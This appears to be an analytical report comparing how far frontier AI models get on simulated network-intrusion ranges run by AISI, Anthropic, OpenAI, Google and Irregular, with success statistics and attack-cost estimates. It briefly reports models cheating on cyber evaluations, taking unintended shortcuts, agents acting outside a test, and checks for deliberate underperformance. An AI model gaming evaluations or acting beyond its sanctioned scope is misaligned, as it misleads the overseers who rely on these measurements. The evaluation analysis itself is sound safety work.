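The flaw in the Equifax simulation dates from 2017 and is well documented. Anthropic acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5 recognised it instantly and reproduced an existing attack. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the model can find flaws in unfamiliar software.

Success on four ranges is also narrower evidence than it appears, because the flaw is old and the Dumbbell networks run a vulnerable version of the same web software as the Equifax simulation. Sonnet 4.5 may have succeeded on several networks largely because it knew how to exploit one product.

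Sonnet 4.5 may have seen descriptions of the scenario in training. The first version of the Incalmo study appeared in January 2025, and Anthropic trained the model on public internet data up to July 2025. Singer and colleagues warn that their benchmark may end up in training data once it is public. Still, Sonnet 4.5 failed three of its five Equifax trials and made no meaningful progress on five other ranges from the same suite. It would probably have done better if it had memorised the solutions.

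Remembering the flaw also helps the attacker only with getting onto the web server. The attacker then has to find the credentials on that server, work out which machines accept them, and reach databases it can't contact directly. Sonnet 4.5 did all of this, so the caveat weakens the evidence about breaking in much more than the evidence about lateral movement.

One could also object that real attackers use known flaws. The Equifax attackers exploited a flaw that had been disclosed two months earlier, and Singer and colleagues restricted their study to known vulnerabilities partly because attackers use them. A model that can exploit every well-known flaw would be useful to a criminal who looks for outdated systems.

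Anthropic went further and suggested that AI agents could cut the time between a flaw being disclosed and being exploited from months to hours. That may well happen, but the Equifax result provides little evidence for it. A newly disclosed flaw isn't in a model's training data, so the model would have to develop an attack from the announcement. OpenAI's Firewall Evasion scenario, which relies on a vulnerability from 2025, comes closer to testing that ability.

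### Different tests for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported "the first successful solve of a (non-assisted) network challenge by a Claude model". This seems to contradict the September results, in which Sonnet 4.5 had already succeeded on whole networks without the toolkit.

"Network challenge" probably refers to a different test. In the Opus 4.5 card, "Network" is a category of CTFs in which a model has to explore a network and exploit vulnerabilities on several machines. The category has one easy challenge and three medium ones. By Anthropic's difficulty scale, a medium challenge takes a person roughly 1.5 to 4 hours. Anthropic also used network challenges with a special attack harness, which would explain "non-assisted". The Incalmo ranges do not appear in the cyber evaluation.

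These challenges probably resemble those that Irregular ran on the previous model. Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* describes a Network Attack Simulation category in which the goal is still to find a secret flag. Solving one of these challenges is more like GPT-5's success on a four-machine challenge in August 2025 than like stealing data from a simulated credit bureau.

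Opus 4.5 had standard security tools and 30 trials per challenge, and Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if at least one trial succeeded. Anthropic saw no sign that refusals had lowered the scores. The number of challenges is unclear because the text lists four, but the caption of the results chart refers to six.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model had solved all of the network challenges under the same conditions. The caption gives the score as 5 out of 5, although the text again lists four challenges. Either way, later models could not score higher in this category.

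If Opus 4.6 solved each of five challenges in only one attempt out of ten, it would still have about an 81% chance of solving all five at least once in 30 trials of each. Anthropic also says that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever training version scored highest. This is sensible for estimating risk but can make the released model look stronger than it is. Anthropic cautioned that success over many attempts may not directly help novices, who need a model that can do everything on its own.

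The two cards therefore show improvement on small networks, but not whether either Opus model could complete the five ranges on which Sonnet 4.5 had failed, or complete the Equifax simulation more often than 2 times in 5. Rerunning the same nine ranges would have answered both questions.

### Mythos Preview and the private range

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic initially made available only to vetted partners, seems to have been a much larger step. *Section 3*, an independent summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, lists these results from external testers:

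- Mythos Preview was the first model to solve a private cyber range end to end. The ranges contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials.
- It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert more than 10 hours. No other frontier model had done so.
- It failed to complete a range that simulated operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

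The first two items may describe the same result, since both report that no model had succeeded before. The first introduces the kind of range, and the second could be the example. The summary does not name the tester or the range, or give the number of attempts.

The corporate simulation may also be AISI's range The Last Ones. AISI has one corporate range and one industrial range, Cooling Tower, which matches the one success and one failure. AISI's estimate of 20 expert hours is consistent with "more than 10", though that would be a strangely cautious description. According to the summary, performance also kept rising with the token limit, as AISI found on its range. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both AISI ranges, which implies that the earlier version had not completed both.

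This doesn't prove that the results are the same. Other partners, including Irregular, also build private scenarios, and one of them could have built a corporate range with a 10-hour estimate. But counting the private range, the corporate simulation and The Last Ones separately would probably count one completion three times. Without the name of the range's builder, the evidence supports counting only one.

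Mythos Preview had to reach the end of the range for this one completion, while Sonnet 4.5 needed to obtain only one critical asset for its Equifax success. The external testers concluded that Mythos Preview could carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on small company networks with weak security, no active defenses and little monitoring. In September 2025, Anthropic had described Sonnet 4.5's five failures as evidence of "a critical gap" in this ability.

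## Which models have finished the UK AI Security Institute's attack simulations?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of AISI's attack simulations, completing The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation a few weeks later. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed a harder simulation, Zero Energy, in every run that was not cut short. AISI publishes success counts for most of these results, which makes them easier to interpret than OpenAI's pass verdicts, although ten attempts still leave a lot of uncertainty.

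### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI introduced its two custom-built ranges in early 2026, when it tested seven language models on them. SpecterOps, a US security company, worked on The Last Ones, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

The Last Ones covers an attack from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of a network. The network has roughly 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The model already has access to the network. It starts without credentials and has to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI reports that AISI instructed the agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a later evaluation on its ranges.

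The weaknesses in The Last Ones form a chain, and AISI counts how many of its 32 steps a model completes. It plots this count against the number of tokens the model has used and marks the most important steps as milestones. The count can't be compared between ranges. Cooling Tower has only 7 steps, but it was first completed later than The Last Ones, so its steps must be larger or harder on average.

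Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. A model has to get through a section of ordinary IT before it can reach the industrial equipment, and both GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in that section. AISI therefore cautions that the failure doesn't necessarily show that Mythos Preview is bad at attacking industrial systems.

The budget is 100 million tokens per attempt, but AISI gave some models more attempts at that budget than others. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten. Four older models had only five, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped at 10 million tokens. A chart of averages may therefore make the older models' results look more certain than they are.

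### Results from April and May 2026

The table lists the models AISI ran at the full budget. A dash means AISI's posts and the press reports on them give no figure.

| Model | Attempts at The Last Ones | Completed | Average steps (of 32) | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 each | 0 | – | Not completed |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | – | Not completed |
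| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 16 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 | 22 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 10 | 2 | about 22 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 10 | 3 | – | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 | – | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6, mostly because it completed three of its ten runs. The ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three completed runs account for 96 of those. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

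This comparison is slightly biased against Mythos Preview, because it excludes that model's three best runs and none of Opus 4.6's. Still, it suggests that Mythos Preview often stalled around the middle of the chain, and that runs that got past that point had a good chance of finishing. The increase from 16 to 22 comes more from a new ability to sometimes finish the chain than from steady improvement in every run.

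GPT-5.5 came next, around the end of April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and The Decoder both report that it completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the figure as 3 of 10. AISI did not explain the change there. It may have run the model again or revised the count of the original runs. A difference of one success hardly matters for judging the model, but citations of either figure should name the report it comes from.

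The same May post introduced a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved at a different point in its development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that large gains in capability don't always require a new model release. A claim that "Mythos Preview" can or can't complete a range is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the checkpoint.

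Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were still behind in AISI's tests that summer. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far along The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 had. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats these range comparisons as weaker evidence than its results on single tasks, because it has many more single tasks than ranges.

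AISI has published less about how later models do on these two ranges. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its cyber ranges in an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, but the public accounts of that evaluation mostly concern agents that acted outside the test, the subject of AISI's *Incident Report*. No post listed on AISI's blog by late October announces a result for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra on The Last Ones or Cooling Tower. GPT-6 Astra could very probably finish The Last Ones, but this is an inference from what it later did on a harder range.

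In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It didn't say in its April and May posts whether any of the completions relied on a shortcut. OpenAI's experience with unintended routes shows that shortcuts can change a verdict, so it would be useful to know how many of the completed runs followed the chain the designers planned.

### What ten attempts can establish

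A success rate from ten attempts is a rough estimate. Wilson's method, a standard approximation, gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 11% to 60% for 3 completions in 10, 31% to 83% for 6 in 10, and 6% to 51% for GPT-5.5's original 2 in 10. The stricter exact method, used for the intervals in earlier sections, gives wider ranges of 7% to 65% for 3 in 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10.

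The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap a lot, although this doesn't prove that the checkpoints are equally good. If nine completions fell at random among the twenty runs, one checkpoint would lead the other by at least three completions about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better.

The newer checkpoint is probably better than the first, because the results on both ranges favor it. The first checkpoint did not complete Cooling Tower. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, but AISI did not state how many attempts the first checkpoint had, so this calculation may not apply exactly.

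Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is also less certain than the word "first" suggests. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts, and Opus 4.6 finished in none of its ten. If both models had the same chance of finishing, all three completions would still belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. Opus 4.6 may have been unlucky, and its true completion rate could be as high as 28%.

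GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint can't be ranked on this evidence, because two completions versus three is a difference you would expect from repeating the test with the same model.

Ten attempts can establish that a model can finish the attack and that its success rate is not close to 100%. A model with a true success rate of 90% would complete three or fewer of ten runs only about once in 100,000 such tests. So in April 2026 the best models were clearly able to complete the whole attack but unreliable at it, at least with 100 million tokens.

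OpenAI's scoring rule would have hidden this, since both Mythos Preview checkpoints would almost certainly have received the same pass on The Last Ones.

### How April's "first" fits with earlier solves

In April 2026, AISI announced that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve The Last Ones from start to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported unassisted solves on their own ranges since August 2025, but those reports concern other networks and use other definitions of success, so they don't contradict AISI's claim.

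| Test | Size | What counted as success | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Privilege Escalation (OpenAI) | 2 machines | Reading protected information | ChatGPT agent, 1 of 30 attempts |
| Equifax simulation (Anthropic) | 48 databases plus web servers | Obtaining at least one critical asset | Sonnet 4.5, 2 of 5 attempts |
| Online Retailer (OpenAI) | 4 machines and a cloud storage container | Obtaining the sensitive data | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at least 1 of 16 attempts |
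| The Last Ones (AISI) | About 20 machines | Completing all 32 steps | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |

The overlap between the tests helps show whether The Last Ones is harder than the developers' tests or whether AISI simply tested these models later and less often. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed 12 of OpenAI's 15 scenarios and GPT-5.4 had passed 11. Opus 4.6 had solved all of Anthropic's network challenges, and Sonnet 4.5 had taken data in the Equifax simulation. AISI had already run all four models on The Last Ones, and none finished it.

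For any single model, this could be luck. A model that succeeds in 1 attempt out of 10 would usually pass one of OpenAI's scenarios, but it would complete none of ten AISI runs about 35% of the time, and none of five runs about 59% of the time.

AISI gave the six models that preceded Mythos Preview a combined 40 runs at The Last Ones with the full budget, and none reached the end. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if each run had a 10% chance of success, all 40 would fail only about 1.5% of the time. The Last Ones was very probably harder for these models than most of the scenarios they had solved elsewhere.

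The Equifax simulation has more than twice as many machines as The Last Ones, so size doesn't explain the difference. But its 48 databases play a similar role, and a model that has worked out how to reach one can probably reach the others with little extra work. Anthropic also required only one critical asset for success, while AISI required the whole chain. The equivalent of Sonnet 4.5's Equifax success could therefore count as only partial progress on The Last Ones.

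Differences in help don't explain the later date either. None of these four results involved hints or a toolkit like Incalmo. AISI's agent did have some security tools beyond the usual collection, but if they had any effect, they should have made an early completion more likely.

The first completion of a long, fully specified attack chain therefore dates from April 2026. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arguably made the first unassisted intrusion into a simulated network of several machines earlier, in November 2025.

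### Zero Energy, a range without a planted route

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower contain weaknesses planted for the attacker to find. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, has no planted route to the objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) calls it the institute's hardest range to date.

AISI built the range with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate systems of Windows accounts for corporate, management and research use, with protections such as a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines.

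The model starts on a Kali Linux machine with access to the network but no account on the company's systems. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and prove it by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models only this objective, so the runs count as unassisted.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the other one short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

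These performances are much more reliable than those on The Last Ones, and a dozen runs are enough to show it. With 12 successes out of 12, the true success rate is very likely above about 75%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is also too large to attribute to luck, for any plausible number of GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Even if AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol only three times, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 455 if the two models were equally good.

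Help Net Security quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. This is partly to be expected, because the models had to discover a route that the designers didn't know, whereas in a range with planted weaknesses an attacker can succeed by recognising each one.

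The result is less impressive because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services straight from the starting machine, although they still had no login credentials. AISI had intended them to compromise the network's outward-facing machines first and work inwards. Mathur quotes AISI's researchers as saying the models had started "from a position of assumed compromise".

The runs still count as end-to-end solves, but they started closer to the objective than AISI had planned, and nobody yet knows how often the models would have got through the outer layer. AISI intends to test starts outside and inside the network separately in the next version, which should show how much the mistake helped.

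It is also unclear how Zero Energy compares in difficulty with the older ranges. AISI regards it as harder. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. But the prediction was about the intended version, with the outer layer in place.

### Would a human expert be cheaper and more reliable?

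A model that fails in seven attempts out of ten could be a good substitute for an expert who could do the job in 20 hours, depending on the price of a run and the consequences of failing.

AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These runs cost far less than 20 hours of expert work, but none of these models finished The Last Ones in the tests AISI has described. A fair comparison would use the cost per completed attack.

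This cost is the price of one run divided by the success rate. At 3 completions in 10 runs, an attacker needs about 3.3 runs on average for each success. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour, or $2,000 for the whole job. The first version of Mythos Preview would be cheaper than the expert if a run cost less than $600, which is about seven times the cost of a run with Opus 4.6. For the newer checkpoint, with 6 completions in 10 runs, the limit would be $1,200.

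AISI's cost figures don't include Mythos Preview, so they don't show whether its runs cost more or less than the limit. The limit is also uncertain. It would be about $220 per run if the first checkpoint's true success rate was at the bottom of its 95% interval, and about $1,200 if it was at the top. All of these limits are proportional to the hourly wage. The objection about cost was therefore reasonable in April 2026, but far from proven.

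The human side of the comparison is uncertain because the 20 hours for The Last Ones are an estimate, not a measured time. AISI did time human experts on more than a third of its short tasks, but warns that even those times would vary with the expert. The 20-hour estimate also assumes that the expert finishes. If some experts would not finish, their reliability would be below 100% and their cost per completed attack would be higher too.

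The model's unreliability matters less if an attacker can try again. At a 30% success rate, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one completion, and seven give 92%. At 60%, three attempts give 94%. An attacker can also run the attempts at the same time. But a failed attempt on a real network might alert the defenders, whereas one on a practice range costs only money. For an attacker who gets only one chance, the success rate per attempt matters most, and a good human expert may well have been the better choice in the spring of 2026.

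On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Every run that ended normally succeeded, so there are no failed runs to add to these costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget.

A human expert charging $100 an hour would have to finish Zero Energy in about 1 hour and 40 minutes to match GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, or in a little over four hours to match GPT-6 Astra's. An expert seems unlikely to find a new route through a hardened network that quickly, even with the misconfigured router. At $50 an hour, the expert would still have less than three and a half hours to match GPT-6.2 Astra.

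These are only the token costs of an attack, which would also require someone to build the software that runs the model, choose a target and get access to its network. AISI also tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a member of the public couldn't buy the same run for $168. But the figures show that, on this range, a human expert is no longer cheaper than the tokens or less likely to fail.

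## What has Google reported about Gemini and complete intrusions?

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model had solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that mostly test single skills, but none of 13 challenges that require a whole attack. Its model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, the latest from August 2026, also report no complete attack. But these cards don't give the number of challenges each model solved, so a later model could have completed an attack without the cards showing it.

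### The 50 single-skill challenges

Google's test set grew out of a study, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, in which Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical patterns of attack, such as phishing and malware. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that demand the most time, money or skill from a human attacker. They think the main danger is that AI could make these stages far less demanding.

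Google began with separate skills because a model that can do only one stage of an attack is still useful to a criminal who lacks the expertise for just that stage.

The set has 50 CTF challenges from Irregular's private library: 2 very simple, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. A hard challenge requires the attacker to combine several insights and is difficult even for experienced practitioners. Because the challenges are private, models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training.

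Some of the 50 challenges may come close to a small intrusion. In one type, Network Attack Simulation, the model has to use several skills to reach a broader objective in a simulated network. Irregular's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also include this category. Google later described the 50 challenges as tests of individual bottleneck tasks, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. Because Google doesn't publish results by type, a Gemini model may have got through a small network, as GPT-5 did in the four-machine challenge, without this appearing in Google's results.

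Gemini 2.0 Flash, the first model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, solved 11 of the 50 tasks. It solved both of the simplest, 4 easy, 4 medium and 1 hard. It could run up to 30 commands per attempt. Many failures came from simple errors in commands, which were most harmful in tasks with many steps. The model also tended to fall back on generic strategies or keep trying slight variations of something that had already failed.

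### The 13 complete attacks

Google expected these challenges to become too easy for its models, so it developed a harder set with the same partner. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the new set, called v2, simulates full attacks with several stages. In Google's example, the model has to explore the target, exploit a weakness, map the network and then exploit another weakness.

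That example looks like a multi-host intrusion, but some of the 13 attacks may not be. The new set covers all seven attack patterns, which include denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working) and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page that other people visit). Either type of attack can be complete without lateral movement. Google doesn't state how many machines the attacks involve, where the model starts or how long a human would need. It also doesn't say whether v2 shares scenarios with Irregular's CyScenarioBench, so scores on the two can't be compared.

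A success on v2 would probably count as unassisted. The model can run commands and Python scripts and search the web. The software around it prompts it to review its strategy before each action and lets it correct badly formed commands. None of this gives the model a plan of attack. It is less clear whether the task description counts as assistance, because Rodriguez and colleagues gave their model "environment details" along with the goal, and enough detail could amount to a hint.

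Google, like OpenAI on its range, counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt captures the flag, but Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts, while OpenAI allows 16. A model that succeeds in 1 attempt out of 100 would solve a challenge about 53% of the time with 75 attempts and about 15% of the time with 16. The extra attempts make a solve weaker evidence that a model is capable and a failure stronger evidence that it is not.

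### How to read 11 of 12 and 0 of 13

The table shows the counts for each model. A dash means that Google's reports and model cards described here give no figure.

| Model | Hard challenges solved (of 12) | Complete attacks solved (of 13) | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | – | 10–30 |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 | – | 100 (Pro), 200 (Flash), 50 (Deep Think, hard challenges) |
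| Gemini 3 Pro | 11, two by a shortcut | 0 (preliminary) | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | – | – | – |

Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3 Pro was tested under better conditions than earlier models, citing more attempts, longer attempts and better tools. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash both had more attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, so the number of attempts can't explain its lead over them. Longer attempts and new tools, especially web search, more plausibly explain part of that lead.

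Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, two of them by unintended shortcuts. Google's experts examined the transcripts and counted both, because the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and the model could probably have solved them as intended. In the same month, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only a "partial" for an unintended route. Without the two shortcuts, Gemini 3 Pro would have 9 of 12, still well above 6.

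The score of zero on v2 is good evidence of a low success rate if Google ran all 75 attempts at each attack. A model that could complete one of the attacks 4% of the time would fail 75 times in a row only about 5% of the time. However, Google called the v2 results preliminary and did not separately report how many attempts it ran for them.

The two scores may exaggerate the difference between single skills and whole attacks. Suppose a model passes any given stage in 16% of its attempts. It would almost certainly solve a one-stage challenge at least once in 75 attempts, but it would complete a four-stage attack only about once in 1,500 attempts (0.16⁴ ≈ 0.00066). In 75 attempts at each of 13 such attacks, or 975 in total, it would have about a 53% chance of never succeeding. So a model could score close to 12 of 12 on the short challenges and 0 of 13 on the long attacks even if each stage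 of the attacks were no harder than a short challenge.

This is only an illustration, since it assumes that all stages are equally hard and that the model can't retry a failed stage. Google also deliberately made the v2 challenges harder, which probably explains some of the drop. Figures on partial progress would help separate these explanations, but Google published none. A model that always stalled at the last stage would get the same zero as one that never got past the first.

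The failures may also partly reflect how long Google let the model run. Google stopped earlier models after 40 steps and allowed Gemini 3 Pro more, but did not publish the new limit. As with AISI's token limit on The Last Ones, a tight limit on v2 could have cut off attacks that Gemini 3 Pro would otherwise have finished.

Deliberate failure seems a less likely explanation. Google ran automated checks for cases where the model underperformed to appear less dangerous, and found none. It also spot-checked transcripts for faults in the test environments.

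OpenAI and Google used different tests, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's six passes on OpenAI's range in the same month don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was far behind. Some of OpenAI's scenarios were easy, while Google built v2 to remain difficult as its models improved. None of the models from that autumn that AISI ran on The Last Ones finished it. Gemini 3 Pro's zero could mean that v2 is about as hard as The Last Ones, that the model was worse at attacks than its rivals, or some of both.

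### Model cards without counts

Google wrote in November 2025 that it hoped to publish more details about v2, but the model cards that followed give less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the February model card, reports that the new model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro but doesn't give the number of challenges the new model solved in either set. Google also tested the model in Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on each problem. The model was no more capable in this mode, and did considerably worse than without it at equal cost.

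For several smaller models, Google relied mainly on its assessment of a larger or earlier one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers to the results for Gemini 3 Pro, while *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) rely on those for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google ran additional cyber tests on the last two models but reported only that both remained below its critical capability level.

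Gemini 3.7 Flash received its own assessment in August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level. In AI research, Google found that the model could complete individual coding tasks but could not chain them into a whole project without human intervention. The card does not report whether the same was true of cyberattacks.

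The August card links to a separate safety report on Gemini 3.7, which is the most likely place to find a newer count. Google DeepMind says on its frontier safety page that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards summarise them. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the card for the next model, refers back to the assessment of 3.7 Flash.

Google's public benchmarks for newer models mostly test skills other than completing a network intrusion. Google DeepMind lists three cybersecurity tests on a page that includes results for Gemini 4 Hydrogen: CWE-Bench v2, SEC-bench Pro and WebExploitBench. Judging by their names, these cover software flaws and attacks on websites, and none appears to involve a network of several machines. Google DeepMind has also described safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon, such as sealing off test environments before high-risk evaluations, but these don't show how far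 the model can get in an attack.

The same applies to Google's specialised security models. Google DeepMind (2026) tested 3.5 Flash Cyber on CyberGym, a benchmark of hundreds of real software vulnerabilities, and on a separate set of hard-to-find flaws. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that Wiz, a cloud security firm, ran 3.8 Flash Cyber on its internal penetration-testing benchmark. The model's recall was 7.5–9.7% higher than that of other leading models, at a fraction of the cost. Recall normally means the share of existing weaknesses that a model finds, so a model can score well without using any of them to reach another machine.

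### Outside tests of Gemini

Independent testers found that a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro was faster than humans at some cyber tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Google DeepMind did not name the testers or publish scores, and its description of the tests doesn't mention a multi-machine range.

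The previous section's AISI results on The Last Ones are for Anthropic, OpenAI and open-weight models, so they can't be used to compare Gemini with its main rivals on a complete intrusion.

### What the absence of a reported solve means

Google reported no unassisted completion of an emulated network intrusion in the Gemini 3 Pro report or in the model cards for 3.1 Pro and 3.5 to 3.7 Flash. These documents don't establish whether the models can do this.

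A model reaches Google's critical level if it would help enough with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Google's experts decide this after reviewing the results, without a set number of challenges that the model must solve. A model could therefore complete one or two of the 13 attacks in a few attempts and still fall below the critical level, and its model card could be worded exactly like those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash.

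Gemini 3.1 Pro could probably have completed at least some of the smaller networks that other developers use. Google DeepMind reports that it scored 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of general command-line work, compared with 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex when all three used the same surrounding software. Opus 4.6 had solved all of Anthropic's network challenges, and GPT-5.3-Codex had passed 12 of OpenAI's 15 scenarios.

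The comparison isn't conclusive, because skill on a command line doesn't guarantee skill at attacks and GPT-5.3-Codex scored its 77.3% with OpenAI's own software. But gpt-5-thinking-mini had already solved OpenAI's two-machine network in August 2025, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, released six months later, could very likely do the same.

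## How far has the gap between single steps and whole intrusions closed?

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard single-skill challenges but none of 13 complete attacks. Other evaluators found a similar gap in OpenAI's models, but that gap has since narrowed a lot. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at Irregular's network attack tasks but solved none of the firm's multi-stage scenarios. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The model was still less reliable on whole scenarios than on most single tasks.

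Single-skill tests became easy first. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score on Cybench, a widely used benchmark, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of more than 10,000 test items, found that leading models scored about 70% on security knowledge but only 20–40% in multi-step contests of attack and defence. Part of that gap comes from the type of task rather than the number of steps, because operating a computer is harder than answering a question. Irregular's tests allow a better comparison, since the firm has tested a series of OpenAI models on both single tasks and whole scenarios.

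### What CyScenarioBench demands that atomic tasks do not

Irregular's atomic tasks fall into three groups. Network Attack Simulation includes mapping a network and getting past firewalls, Vulnerability Research and Exploitation covers finding and exploiting flaws in programs, and Evasion covers avoiding detection. GPT-5.2-Codex solved one atomic task that required finding a cryptographic flaw in a custom protocol and recovering the protected text. The task is hard, but the kind of problem is clear from the start and the task ends once that problem is solved.

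To build a CyScenarioBench scenario, Irregular starts from a real incident and maps the attacker's decisions as a tree of possible routes, noting what each step requires. The new environment it builds around that tree can include login portals, internal wikis, monitoring tools that react to the attacker, and simulated employees whom the model may have to deceive. In some scenarios, the model must pick out a password from a recorded meeting. The model must choose between routes on partial evidence, keep track of what it has already changed, and recover when a step fails.

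The scenarios therefore differ from the atomic tasks in the skills they require as well as in length. Deceiving an employee, for example, isn't one of the three atomic categories, so a model could fail a scenario because it lacks a skill that the atomic tasks never measured. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex attributes the failures to unreliable sequencing and adaptation rather than missing techniques, and calls the pattern a "composition gap". Irregular acknowledges that its tools for measuring how errors build up over a long run are coarse.

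### Irregular's results from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

The table lists the models in order of release. The first three columns of figures are average success rates on atomic tasks. A dash means the system cards and posts described here give no figure.

| Model | Network attack | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success on scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
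| GPT-5 | 49% | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 37% | 41% | 43% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | – | – | 5 of 11 | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% |

The gap was widest in the winter of 2025–26. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex describes partial progress in many scenarios, such as finding a plausible way in, but no completed scenario.

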